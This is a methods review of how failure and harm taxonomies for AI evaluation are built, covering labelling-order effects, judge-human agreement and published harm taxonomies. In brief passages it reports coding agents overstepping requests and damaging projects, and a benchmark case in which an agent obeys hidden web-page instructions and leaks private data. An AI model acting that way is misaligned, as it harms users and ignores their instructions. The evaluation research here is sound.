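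The order in which labels are tested also changes which model has the larger share of failures labelled Collapse. When Collapse is tested first, the share is 90.2% for Neural-Chat and 62.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. When Drift is tested first, it falls to 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and to at most 26.1% for Neural-Chat.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose leading category stayed the same, and it was also the judge. Beesetty's design can't show whether the category stayed the same because the model's failures are easier to tell apart or because it was more decisive about its own answers.

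Four categories can be tested in 24 orders, but only six give different results, because Mismodeling applies only to failures with no evidence for any other category. Across those six orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and Drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. Each was the largest category in three of the six. The 50-point range for Collapse is the overlap $b$ in the formula above. Weak models add to the overlap, but it was still 38.7% without the four models that answered fewer than 10% of problems correctly. Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse dominates and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, which doesn't depend on the order.

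Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested small models compressed to run on ordinary computers. The models used weather tools to answer requests in Polish, and each failure got the first label that matched in a fixed order. For one model, only 39 of 140 failures matched only one rule, so reversing the order would relabel the other 101 (72%). Prejzner therefore relies on counts of all the tags that apply to each failure.

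### Whether the judge's evidence was right

Counting all the evidence removes the tie-break, but the evidence still has to be right. Beesetty had one native speaker of each of the eleven languages review answers, 179 in total. The reviewers agreed closely with the judge on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but agreement was little better than chance on whether the 142 answers the reviewers considered wrong showed Collapse (kappa 0.093). Only the judge marked Collapse in 56 of these 142 answers, and only the reviewer did in 14.

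Such a low figure could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that the judge applied it oddly. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. On the 121 answers that the second reviewer did not mark as unclear, the two sets of human labels agreed at a kappa of 0.659, while neither set agreed with the judge's labels at more than 0.094.

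Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions word for word. The model's kappa with the second reviewer rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers that the judge and both reviewers labelled clearly. Its kappa with its own earlier labels was only 0.197.

The original instructions differed from the reviewers' in four ways:

- They counted a part of the problem that the model "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' definition covered only noticing.
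- They told the judge to look for every kind of failure in every answer, while reviewers answered one yes/no question about answers already judged wrong.
- They gave no example.
- They told the judge to compare the answer with the reference solution.

The experiment changed all four at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Telling a judge to look for every kind of failure may lead it to find several. If so, the true overlap between Collapse and Drift could be well below half. The rerun's new instructions covered only Collapse, so the results can't show whether this happened.

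The two human reviewers may have agreed partly because they both saw the same example and looked for cases like it. In that example, a model works out a quantity and then leaves it out of the last step.

Comparing the judge with a second model would not have revealed the problem with the instructions. Using the original instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an agreement score of 0.333 with the judge, but only 0.064 and 0.090 with the two people.

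### A translation error that looked like a model failure

Among the 142 wrong answers, the judge assigned Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did (66.2% against 36.6%). Beesetty compared the languages and found that nearly all of the excess came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali, and much of it from two problems, which suggests that the judge does not overuse the label in general.

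In both problems, the task is to find the percentage of puppies with spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", which makes 702 spotted puppies. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so a reader of either should get 99 out of 900, or 11%, but the reference answer is still 801 out of 900, or 89%. None of the twelve models gave the reference answer in either language.

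The judge labeled 27 of the 32 reviewed answers to these faulty translations as Collapse, compared with 4 for the first reviewers and 8 for the second. It faulted models for dropping a detail they had never received. The second Chinese reviewer pointed out, without being asked, that the question didn't mention spots.

Outside these two problems, the judge reported Collapse only 1.17 times as often as the reviewers. Kappa was still just 0.180, so the faulty translations explain much of the excess but not the low agreement. Even in the 25 answers where the translations of the two problems were intact, the judge reported Collapse in 76% and the reviewers in 28%. However, 21 of those answers were in Telugu, which Beesetty reviewed personally.

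Beesetty had already compared the numbers in each translation to look for mistakes. That check caught a Chinese problem in which every apartment was vacant instead of eight in each complex, but it couldn't detect the missing spots because all the numbers were intact. The taxonomy also had no category for a faulty question, so even a judge that detected the mistake would have had to count it against the model.

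Prejzner found a similar mistake. In some tasks, models had to give an average and failed if they used a tool to get it, though the prompt never forbade tools. One model used tools on every such task at three levels of compression and was marked as if it had disobeyed. The software also recorded some correct numbers as missing because they were in the wrong data format.

### Four checks before comparing models

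Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

1. Reverse the order of the tests. If the leading category changes, report the share of failures with any evidence for each category.
2. Report how often categories occur together.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the difficult cases. An early sample from six languages showed almost no gap between the judge and the reviewers (62.1% against 58.6%), because the first reviews to arrive were for languages in which the models did best.
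4. If a judge reports a category more often than people do, find the records responsible before describing the gap as a bias.

The first two checks take almost no work if the team has stored evidence for every category. If coders stop at the first match, or a judge returns only its final label, someone has to go through the records again. The third check works much better with two people per record. With only one, Beesetty would have concluded that the category was unusable.

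The study covers eight problem structures, all school-level maths, and one taxonomy that Beesetty designed. Another taxonomy might have much less overlap between categories, which would make the order matter less. The human sample was also too small to test whether better labels would change how the models rank. They might not, since a judge and a person can disagree about many individual answers and still arrive at similar totals. The effect of the order follows from how any first-match rule counts failures, but its size depends on the taxonomy and the records.

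### When a fixed order makes sense

Some failures make others impossible to assess. *CTBench* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose faults in telecom networks, has experts check first whether the agent gave a readable answer, then whether its list of causes is complete, and only then whether the details are right. If the answer is unreadable, the experts can't tell whether the agent identified the wrong device.

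The last step is harder to defend because it probably understates how often agents pick the wrong device. The experts record a wrong device only if the agent has mostly understood how the fault arose, so they count an agent that gets both wrong only under the mechanism. Agreement between the experts can't reveal this undercount, because they all follow the same order and use it to settle disagreements.

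*Coherence Collapse* likewise sorts failed coding runs by the first stage at which they fall short, in the order the work is done: finding the right files, reading the right functions, then editing them. But 914 runs edited the right functions and still failed, and the study divides these into nine types by a fixed order of precedence. One type is "confused thrashing", in which the agent makes at least three attempts at the right file and none survives. Another is a nearly correct edit that the agent later overwrites. An agent can do both in one run, so the counts of 266 and 97 depend partly on which type takes precedence. Their combined share of the 914 runs, 39.7%, is the same whichever of the two comes first.

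Other teams ask for the main failure instead of the first match. In *ChainWorld* (2026), an LLM judge gave each of 320 failed runs on desktop tasks one primary category. The team found 96 of the runs (30%) ambiguous and had a stronger model judge them again and name one concrete, dominant mechanism for each. This makes the labels more specific, but it can hide a second failure in those runs. Developers of harm taxonomies face the same choice, and the MIT AI Risk Repository assigns each risk to a single domain.

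### Separate labels for symptom, cause and outcome

Many ties arise because the categories describe different aspects of a failure. "Ignored an instruction" describes what an agent did, "lost track of the conversation" explains why, and "deleted user data" describes a consequence. All three can be true of the same event.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* labels symptoms, causes and outcomes separately. A language model searched 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. In one, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the shape of the whole presentation. The symptoms were misreading the developer's intent and acting without being asked. The cause was doing more than the request called for, and the outcome was damage that was easy to undo.

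Separate labels also let researchers examine which symptoms do damage. A quarter of the episodes with faulty code damaged the project or system, compared with 8.5% of all episodes.

Two researchers labelled 100 episodes to test the scheme and then settled their differences. An LLM judge labelled the same episodes:

| What was labelled | Agreement between the two people | Judge's accuracy against the settled labels |
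|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 79% | 84% |
| Cause | 65% | 72% |
| Severity of damage | 71% | 64% |
| Location of damage | 76% | 86% |
| Whether the log shows a resolution | 92% | 96% |
| Who resolved it | 85% | 88% |

The figures for location and for who resolved the problem come from only 29 and 34 episodes, respectively. All the figures are raw agreement, not corrected for chance. The judge found no visible resolution in 91% of all episodes, so a coder who always gave that answer would score about as well as the two people did.

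The severity figure is more worrying. The study reports that developers lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of episodes, which is probably too high. The judge matched the researchers' severity labels on just 64 of the 100 test episodes. If those 100 were typical, the judge labeled about 90 of them "effort or trust" and about ten something else. The researchers then chose "effort or trust" for at most about 74 episodes, the 64 matches plus those ten. The remaining episodes weren't necessarily more harmful, since the scheme also has labels for no damage and for damage not visible in the log.

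Causes are hard to identify because a chat log often doesn't contain them. The judge chose "cannot determine" for 26.9% of episodes. For another 36.5%, it chose "instruction-following failure", meaning the agent didn't follow a clear instruction and the log doesn't show a more specific reason. That label mostly repeats the symptom. If symptoms and causes were mixed in one list, readers might not notice how few failures have a real explanation.

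*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines a failure taxonomy and a harm taxonomy in a benchmark of 1,000 simulated agent runs, 497 of them unsafe. Each unsafe run has a risk source (8 categories), a failure mode (14) and a real-world harm (10). If a web page contains hidden instructions and the agent obeys them by posting private data, the page is the risk source, the disclosure is the failure mode and the loss of privacy is the harm.

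Each of the three dimensions still allows only one label. Annotators choose the earliest factor that made the run unsafe as the source, the dominant unsafe behaviour as the failure mode and the principal consequence as the harm. Li, Luo and colleagues accept that this can miss a second valid reading. When three annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe runs, they matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on source, 67.3% on failure mode and 84.7% on harm. If errors on the three dimensions were independent, an annotator would match all three labels only about 48% of the time. The full review of the benchmark changed five verdicts on whether a run was safe, but 165 of the more detailed labels.

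Models did far worse than human annotators. GPT-5.4 chose the expected source in 33.6% of unsafe runs, the expected failure mode in 13.5% and the expected harm in 30.2%. Some of these errors may be defensible. In one run, the expected failure mode was choosing a malicious tool, but models chose broader categories, such as acting without confirmation or with too much access. An agent that uses a malicious tool without asking may fit both descriptions, yet the benchmark accepts only one answer. But human annotators faced the same rule, so ambiguity can't explain most of the gap between GPT-5.4's 13.5% and their 67.3%.

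### What multiple labels cost

When a failure can have several labels, the percentages of failures with each label can add up to more than 100%. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, agents violated a developer's constraint in 38.3% of episodes, but these violations make up only 29.3% of labels because the average episode has 1.31 symptom labels. Only the 29.3% figure is comparable with MAST's published percentages, which are also shares of labels.

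The amount of overlap a judge reports also depends on its instructions. The judge in the coding study was told to prefer a single symptom per episode, and it assigned two or more to 30% of episodes. Beesetty's judge had to check for every kind of failure, and it found more than one in half of the wrong answers. Because the instructions differed, we can't use these two figures to determine which study's failures actually overlap more.

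Exact agreement also becomes harder to reach. If two coders make six independent yes/no decisions about a run and agree on each one 90% of the time, they will agree on all six only 53% of the time ($0.9^6$). Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, used six failure labels and allowed several per run. They compared an LLM evaluator with subject experts on 73 runs, using measures that give credit for partial overlap. If $E$ is the expert's set of labels and $J$ is the evaluator's,

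$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|E \cap J|}{|E \cup J|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2|E \cap J|}{|E| + |J|}.$$

Suppose an agent stops when it finds that a required file is missing. The expert labels this an incomplete procedure and an execution failure, while the evaluator chooses only the first. Exact agreement is zero, but the Jaccard overlap is 1/2 and $F_1$ is 2/3. Huang and colleagues report these averages:

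| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one label in common, or no labels from either | 68.5% |
| $F_1$ | 0.606 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.572 |
| Identical sets of labels | 47.9% |

The evaluator and the expert gave identical labels in just under half of the runs and shared no labels in almost a third. The exact-match rate alone understates how well the evaluator did, but even with partial credit, the evaluator isn't reliable enough to explain an individual run.

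Agreement also varied between agents, which makes comparisons risky. The evaluator found incomplete procedures in 65.9% of runs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 47.1% of runs by Claude Code with the Opus model. But in nearly half of the 15 Codex runs that experts checked, the evaluator and the experts had no labels in common. Huang and colleagues use the labels only to describe broad trends.

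Their percentages are shares of all of an agent's runs, including successful ones, and a run can have several labels or none. The six figures for Claude Code with Opus could be mistaken for a breakdown of its failures because they happen to add up to 98.9%. For the agent that the team built itself, the corresponding figures add up to 152.9%.

A team that needs a single label for each failure can record every category that fits before choosing one. It can then publish the share of failures that fit each category and the share that fit only that category. These figures, $a$ and $a-b$ in the formula, show how far a different tie-break could move the rate. For Collapse, they would have been 76.4% and 26.4%.

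## How published harm taxonomies were built, and where they differ

Developers checking a system for possible harms usually start from a published list, and the people who made the best-known lists worked in very different ways. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) used research papers to build a taxonomy for people who design products. AIAAIC, which runs one of the two incident databases that Li and colleagues coded, recruited volunteers to write a taxonomy that the general public could understand. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes the AIAAIC taxonomy.

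The MIT AI Risk Repository collects other people's published lists and sorts their entries into one scheme. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *The AI Risk Repository*, which they updated in March 2026. The AI Incident Database, the other source that Li and colleagues used, hosts several taxonomies side by side, including one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

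| | Shelby and colleagues | AIAAIC | MIT AI Risk Repository | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source material | 172 papers and reports | Earlier taxonomies, human rights charters, 1,500+ incidents | 74 published frameworks | Reports of incidents |
| Coders | Two researchers extracted harms, and the team grouped them | 25+ volunteers | Three of the researchers, one per risk | CSET's annotators, each with a separate record |
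| Consolidation | Three rounds of clustering, often named after the dominant term | Rough consensus | Start from one existing taxonomy and add what doesn't fit | None, since the taxonomies stay separate |
| Test of agreement | Discussion, no figure | Krippendorff's alpha, but no value published | No formal study | Possible from the separate records |
| Categories | 5 types, 20 sub-types | 9 types, 69 specific harms | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Depends on the taxonomy |
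| Intended user | Practitioners who know little about harms | The public, journalists, campaigners, policymakers | Developers, regulators, auditors, researchers | People who study incidents |
| Discarded codes | Main text gives the number of codes per theme, but no list | Not listed | All extracted risks are public | Separate annotations remain visible |

None of these lists comes purely from observed harms. Shelby and colleagues came closest to inductive coding, but most of their data were researchers' descriptions of harm, and they reused existing categories where they could. AIAAIC's volunteers mixed methods, drafting categories from earlier work and then revising them while labelling incidents. Slattery and colleagues mainly sorted earlier lists. Annotators who apply CSET's taxonomy to a new incident code deductively.

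The lists also borrow from one another. AIAAIC's volunteers reviewed the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, and the MIT repository contains both that taxonomy and AIAAIC's. If all three include privacy, their agreement is much weaker evidence for the category than it would be if three teams had arrived at it independently.

### How 169 codes became 20 harms

Shelby and colleagues searched the computing literature in 2022 for phrases such as "AI harm", "allocative harm" and "representational harm", and found 85 papers. They added 125 more sources from references and other organisations' publications, then excluded 38 that had no full text or did not meet their criteria. Two researchers independently extracted the harms that each source described and created a new code for each new kind of harm.

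Two of the search terms, allocative and representational harms, became two of the five main types in the finished taxonomy. The team included them because they were already dominant in machine learning research. The search could still find papers about other harms, and about 80% of the sources described more than one type. But the results can't show how prominent these two types would have been if the team hadn't searched for them by name.

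The team first made simple merges, such as combining "physical injury" with "physical harm" and online stalking with other forms of harassment. If one term in a cluster was much more common in the literature and broad enough to cover the rest, it became the cluster's name. The team repeated the clustering three times to keep the list manageable for a practitioner with little knowledge of the subject.

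| Type of harm | Initial codes | Final sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Representational (how systems portray social groups) | 14 | 6 |
| Allocative (who gets opportunities and resources) | 11 | 2 |
| Quality of service (systems that work worse for some groups) | 10 | 3 |
| Interpersonal (effects on relationships, safety and sense of self) | 66 | 4 |
| Societal | 68 | 5 |
| Total | 169 | 20 |

The interpersonal and societal types contain 79% of the codes but only nine of the 20 sub-types. An interpersonal sub-type combines more than 16 codes on average, compared with between two and three for a representational one. One interpersonal sub-type, "diminished health and well-being", covers vehicle collisions, damaged reputations and the distress of a woman who kept seeing adverts for maternity clothes after a miscarriage. A company would need quite different people to handle each of these harms.

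Representational harm kept more detail because an earlier taxonomy for image-labeling software had already named its sub-types. Shelby and colleagues adopted those names to give researchers consistent terms. They kept "alienating social groups" even though they found no other work in their collection that described it. A frequency threshold of two would probably have removed it. The taxonomy's level of detail therefore partly reflects how much earlier researchers had written about each type, and is a poor guide to how many distinct harms each type contains.

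Shelby and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis and, as is usual with that method, report no figure for agreement between coders. They also say that one case can involve several harms and that the taxonomy can draw attention away from harms it doesn't list. Others still use it as a fixed codebook, as *ECHO* did when it asked students to vote on harms.

The list is also dated, because the researchers finished extracting harms in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Grief over a lost AI companion, which has its own subcategory in the Reddit taxonomy, would have to go under diminished health and well-being.

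### AIAAIC's 69 harms

AIAAIC's volunteers included lawyers, journalists, sociologists and computer scientists from several countries. They surveyed about 50 users of the incident repository, reviewed earlier taxonomies and took definitions partly from human rights charters. Outside experts commented on the draft. The charters' influence shows in categories such as loss of the right to due process and loss of freedom of assembly. Someone reading news reports might have merged these into one category for unfair treatment by the state.

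The result distinguishes harms much more finely than the other lists. Some of the distinctions are useful, such as separating bodily injury from a gradual decline in health. Others are hard to apply. An election deepfake could count as electoral interference, political manipulation, loss of the right to free elections, or all three. Annotators can choose as many harms as they find, but two people may still choose different combinations.

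Between February and April 2024, the volunteers tested the taxonomy in nine rounds, producing more than 1,000 annotations on only 39 incidents. About 26 annotations per incident is plenty for finding unclear definitions in familiar cases, but 39 incidents are a weak test of rare categories. If a harm occurs in 2% of incidents, a random sample of 39 has a 45% chance of not containing it. The volunteers picked some incidents because they were clearly different from the others, which may have helped cover rare harms.

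Abercrombie and colleagues' software calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident, and the group revised definitions from week to week to increase consensus. They treat the average alpha as a performance target and expect it to rise, but they don't publish its value or list the categories that changed or disappeared. The group clearly didn't merge everything that caused disagreement, since 69 categories remain, but readers can't tell which harms it dropped.

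Nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy when it was published, although it is meant for people with no training, who may find some of the definitions surprising. For instance, "sexualisation" means sexual interest in a technology, whereas Li and colleagues mostly used the word for pornographic deepfakes.

In the 2024 taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators mark each harm as actual or potential. A harm is actual if the sources on the incident explicitly state that it happened, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. A journalist can then count only actual harms, while a risk manager can include both. Abercrombie and colleagues call the taxonomy a first version and expect to add specific harms more often than new types.

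### How the MIT repository grew

Slattery and colleagues started from a taxonomy of language-model risks that Laura Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. They had looked for an existing taxonomy that fitted the risks well, and chose this one because it was comprehensive and researchers cited it often. They coded as many entries as they could with it, changed the categories to fit the remaining entries, and repeated the process. They acknowledge that starting this way is quicker than writing new categories but imposes a particular "lens" on the material.

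Six of MIT's seven domains correspond to the six areas in the starting taxonomy. The seventh, on AI safety, failures and limitations, has no counterpart there, yet it now holds 26% of the classified risks, more than any other domain. This suggests that the method can add missing categories, but it also shows how much a single popular list can leave out.

The new domain mixes harms with failures. Its subdomains include lack of robustness and lack of transparency, which describe a system rather than the damage it does. The MIT scheme has no subdomain for bodily injury, so if a self-driving car misreads the road and hits a pedestrian, the case would probably go under lack of robustness, whereas AIAAIC would record the injury. MIT also has a separate causal taxonomy, but it records only whether a human or an AI caused a risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release.

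The repository has grown quickly:

| Version | Frameworks | Risks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | About 770 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | About 1,070 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The dates and most of the counts come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) still listed 23 subdomains that December. The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* records the total of 1,612 and the new subdomain, which covers risks from interactions between AI agents. The exact total of 1,725 comes from the March 2026 paper. The announced additions sum to nearly 1,900, so the team either rounded them up or later removed some entries.

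The team also changed how it found frameworks. The first 43 came from a database search in April 2024 that returned more than 13,000 records, from the references and citations of the papers it found, and from a few expert suggestions. The other 31 came from 122 recommendations by experts, authors and visitors to the website. Recommendations are a sensible way to keep a repository current, but they depend on who knows about it. The team excluded documents that were not in English or that covered a single sector, so harms specific to medicine or policing may be missing.

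Citations of the repository need a date because its reported size and subdomain numbering vary. The December 2025 announcement gives two counts, more than 1,700 risks near the top and 1,600 in the standard description at the bottom. In the March 2026 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses them. A reader who matched the two by number would mistake fraud for weapons development.

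### One risk, one subdomain

One researcher classified each risk in the MIT repository and discussed it with the team where necessary. A risk that fitted several subdomains was placed in the most relevant one. Slattery and colleagues did not formally study whether other people would make the same choices, but they recommend such a study.

The single-label rule affects which risks look neglected. Misinformation is the smallest domain, with 5% of the classified risks, but it covers mainly accidental falsehoods because deliberate disinformation is classified under malicious actors, in a subdomain it shares with surveillance. That subdomain has 6% of the risks. If the whole subdomain were moved to misinformation, the misinformation domain would have about 11%, more than human-computer interaction, which has 7%.

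The rule can also leave out a harm that a framework plainly mentions. MIT reports that 56% of documents mention loss of privacy. It does not count AIAAIC's taxonomy among them, although the taxonomy has a category called "privacy loss". MIT's table lists the taxonomy as covering security vulnerabilities and attacks instead, probably because the category's definition refers to cyberattacks.

MIT's table also seems to omit part of what Shelby and colleagues cover. Their "macro socio-economic harms" include unemployment and worse working conditions, but the table doesn't mark their paper for inequality and job quality. It does mark the paper for the concentration of power, which may be where MIT put the whole category. These gaps come from the sorting, so an auditor who wants to know what a framework covers has to read the framework itself.

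About 13% of the extracted risks have no subdomain, because their descriptions were too vague or did not fit MIT's definition of a risk. The team still published everything it extracted in a database, with the original wording. Someone who disagrees with a label can therefore change it and recount, which is much harder with the other taxonomies.

### Why document counts don't measure harm

MIT's statistics show large gaps between subdomains. These are some of the most and least common:

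| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
| Polluted information and loss of shared reality | 16% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
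| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% |

The second column shows only how many documents have an entry for each harm, so it does not rank the harms. The study by Li and colleagues, one of the nine frameworks that MIT added in December 2025, recorded 108 cases of impersonation and two of environmental damage. In MIT's table, it adds one document to the count for each of these harms. Environmental harm is mentioned in 38% of the documents but accounts for 0.4% of the incidents in that study.

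News reports aren't a reliable measure of environmental damage either, because they tend to miss gradual harms. Neither number measures how much water AI uses, so a government would need actual water measurements to find that out.

MIT also counts related papers separately. It includes all three versions of the taxonomy that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021, 2022 and 2023, although the first two cover the same 13 subdomains. These papers are three of the 12 documents that mention unequal performance across groups, so a quarter of the apparent support comes from one research programme.

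The share of risks has a different weakness, because it depends on how finely each author divides a subject. Multi-agent risks and false information each make up 3% of the risks, but about five times as many documents mention false information. One of the five documents on multi-agent risks, by Hammond and colleagues, has entries only in that subdomain and may have supplied many of its risks. The nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 60 risks each, compared with about 18 each for the original 43. Their risks made up roughly a third of the database at that point.

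A low count can mean that a risk is new, that few people take it seriously, or that it fell outside the documents' scope. The team added the multi-agent subdomain only in April 2025, and all five documents that mention it are among the last 18 added. If the team did not recheck the earlier frameworks, 7% is an underestimate. AI welfare was already on the list, but only two documents mention it, and one of those was led by Risto Uuk, one of the repository's researchers.

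Slattery and colleagues state that the repository doesn't capture how likely or severe a risk is. In its guidance, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asks AI assistants that answer questions about its data to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks. The Initiative has a separate incident tracker and an expert survey for questions that the repository doesn't cover. Its *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that displays risks, incidents and governance documents side by side for each subdomain. Users can more easily spot a harm that many frameworks predict but few news reports describe, though the tool doesn't explain the gap.

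### Several taxonomies for one incident

The AI Incident Database uses more than one taxonomy. CSET's taxonomy separates tangible harms, such as an injury, from intangible ones, and harms that have happened from those that might. Another taxonomy in the database classifies the system's goal, the method it used and the cause of its failure.

Suppose the travel-booking assistant's leak of another customer's data were reported as an incident. An analyst using CSET's taxonomy would probably code it as an intangible harm that had already happened. An analyst using the taxonomy of goals, methods and failures might record the goal as booking travel, the method as a language model, and the failure as opening the wrong record. A team with only a harm taxonomy would learn that customers had lost privacy, but not what to repair.

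The database also keeps separate records for CSET's individual annotators, so researchers can find and read the incidents where one annotator saw a harm and another didn't, and calculate agreement for each category. AIAAIC's software compares individual annotations too, but Abercrombie and colleagues publish only the resulting taxonomy.

The disadvantage is that the database provides no single measure of how often each harm occurs. The frequencies depend on which taxonomy is chosen, and the same incidents may look quite different under another one. Comparisons with AIAAIC's repository are even harder. Both databases accept reports from the public, but Abercrombie and colleagues point out that they define harms differently and therefore produce inconsistent results.

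### Where three harms end up

A harm may have its own category in one taxonomy and be nearly invisible in another:

| | Shelby and colleagues | AIAAIC | MIT AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | One sub-type of societal harm | A main type with eight specific harms | One subdomain |
| Erasure of identity | A sub-type of representational harm | Part of stereotyping or cultural dispossession | Probably part of discrimination and misrepresentation |
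| Harm to AI systems | No category | No category | AI welfare and rights |

**Environmental damage** appears in all three taxonomies, but AIAAIC divides it most finely, with separate categories for carbon emissions, water use, energy use, electronic waste, landfill, pollution, biodiversity loss and the depletion of natural resources. In the other two, a problem with a town's water supply would fall in the same category as mining and carbon emissions. Environmental damage accounts for 12% of AIAAIC's categories, 5% of Shelby and colleagues' sub-types and 4% of MIT's subdomains. These percentages reflect how each team divided the subject, not the amount of damage.

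Researchers can even disagree about whether a taxonomy covers environmental harm. Abercrombie and colleagues used a table of ticks to compare their taxonomy with eight others, including one by EPIC, an American privacy group. They gave EPIC no tick for environmental harm, but Slattery and colleagues, apparently using the same 2023 report, recorded that it does cover it. Shelby and colleagues mention reputational harm in their description of diminished health and well-being, yet Abercrombie and colleagues gave them no tick for it. A comparison table also depends on coding decisions, and it can easily miss a harm that has no heading of its own.

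**Erasure of identity** is easiest to find in the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. In one of their examples, a woman planning her wedding to another woman searched for lesbian weddings and kept getting pictures of straight ones. The results left lesbians out without insulting her or attaching a stereotype to lesbians. AIAAIC's definition of stereotyping includes the non-representation of an identity, so an annotator could record the case there. "Cultural dispossession" covers the erasure of ways of speaking and other cultural goods, so it fits a wedding search less well.

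In the MIT scheme, a system's failure to show lesbians at all would probably fall under the subdomain for discrimination and misrepresentation, alongside biased hiring and wrongful arrest. Someone who uses the 24 subdomains as a checklist might test whether a system says degrading things about lesbians and never test whether it leaves them out. The remedies also differ, because a developer can filter out an insult but has to add something to correct an absence. MIT's database keeps the original wording from Shelby and colleagues.

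**Harm to AI systems** is a category only in the MIT repository, where it covers the possible mistreatment of AI systems that turn out to have feelings. The other two teams' scopes make such a category unlikely. Shelby and colleagues studied how algorithmic systems harm people, communities and societies. AIAAIC calls its taxonomy human-centred, concentrates on documented and near-term harms, and defines harm as damage to third parties. Its definition of property damage mentions robots, but damage to a robot would count as harm to its owner.

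Journalists can't report as fact that an AI system suffered until someone establishes that AI systems can suffer, so more incident reports would not add AI welfare to AIAAIC's list. MIT could include AI welfare because its sources discuss possible risks, and because two mentions were enough to keep a subdomain. A rule that kept only subdomains found in at least 5% of documents would remove AI welfare but keep multi-agent risks.

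## What the category list does to later evaluations

Benchmark builders often start from a finished taxonomy. They write test prompts for each category, tell a judge what counts as unsafe, and combine the judge's labels into a score. A harm the taxonomy leaves out gets no prompts and no score, and someone who sees only the results is unlikely to notice the gap.

The safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, is a good case to trace because its builders documented their early choices. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 hazards and describes tests for seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. The benchmark had no tests for the other six: specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice),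 privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content. MLCommons called this version a proof of concept and warned against using it to judge whether a system was safe.

### How MLCommons chose its hazards

A small group drew up the list over ten weeks, with comments from a larger working group that met weekly. They reviewed more than 25 taxonomies, 50 safety datasets, 50 papers and ten sets of company content rules, and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. They then refined the definitions by writing prompts. Little of this was inductive coding, because most of their material was categories other people had already made. They don't list incident records among their sources.

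They gave priority to hazards that are crimes in most countries, or that pose heightened risks to society or to individuals. The last criterion could have covered emotional dependence on a chatbot, but the list has no category for it. Five of the seven tested hazards are essentially crimes.

Vidgen and colleagues also compared their list with 17 others and found similar categories. They had read more than 25 taxonomies before writing the list, so the similarity is weak evidence that nothing important is missing.

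### From a category to a prompt

Experts wrote 725 short fragments, such as "make a bomb", and put them into templates to produce 43,090 prompts, an average of about 59 per fragment. The large total makes the test look broader than it is, because each hazard is tested with only 90 to 120 fragments. If no fragment mentions a particular kind of violence, the test doesn't cover it, however many prompts the templates produce.

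The builders also required each prompt to fit exactly one hazard, to avoid counting a failure twice. They acknowledge that this left a gap. Much of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons involves terrorists, but the benchmark classes terrorism as a violent crime, so they kept it out of the weapons prompts. The benchmark therefore tests both hazards but has no prompts about terrorism involving these weapons, one of the most worrying combinations of the two.

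Unintentional self-harm also went untested. The self-harm category covered only intentional harm, and MLCommons planned to put unintentional harm under specialised advice, which had no tests yet. A chatbot could therefore have recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller for a headache without affecting its results.

The builders also left out requests whose danger depends on context. "What games do 15 year old boys like?" could come from a parent buying a present or from an adult grooming a child. Leaving out such requests makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the child exploitation score weak evidence of how a chatbot handles disguised requests.

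A category can also look well covered even if its tests are all similar. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found seven that mainly test risks from an agent's memory. All seven concentrate on attacks, such as planting false memories. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when its software summarises a long conversation to save space, although this has happened in real use.

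### From a reply to a score

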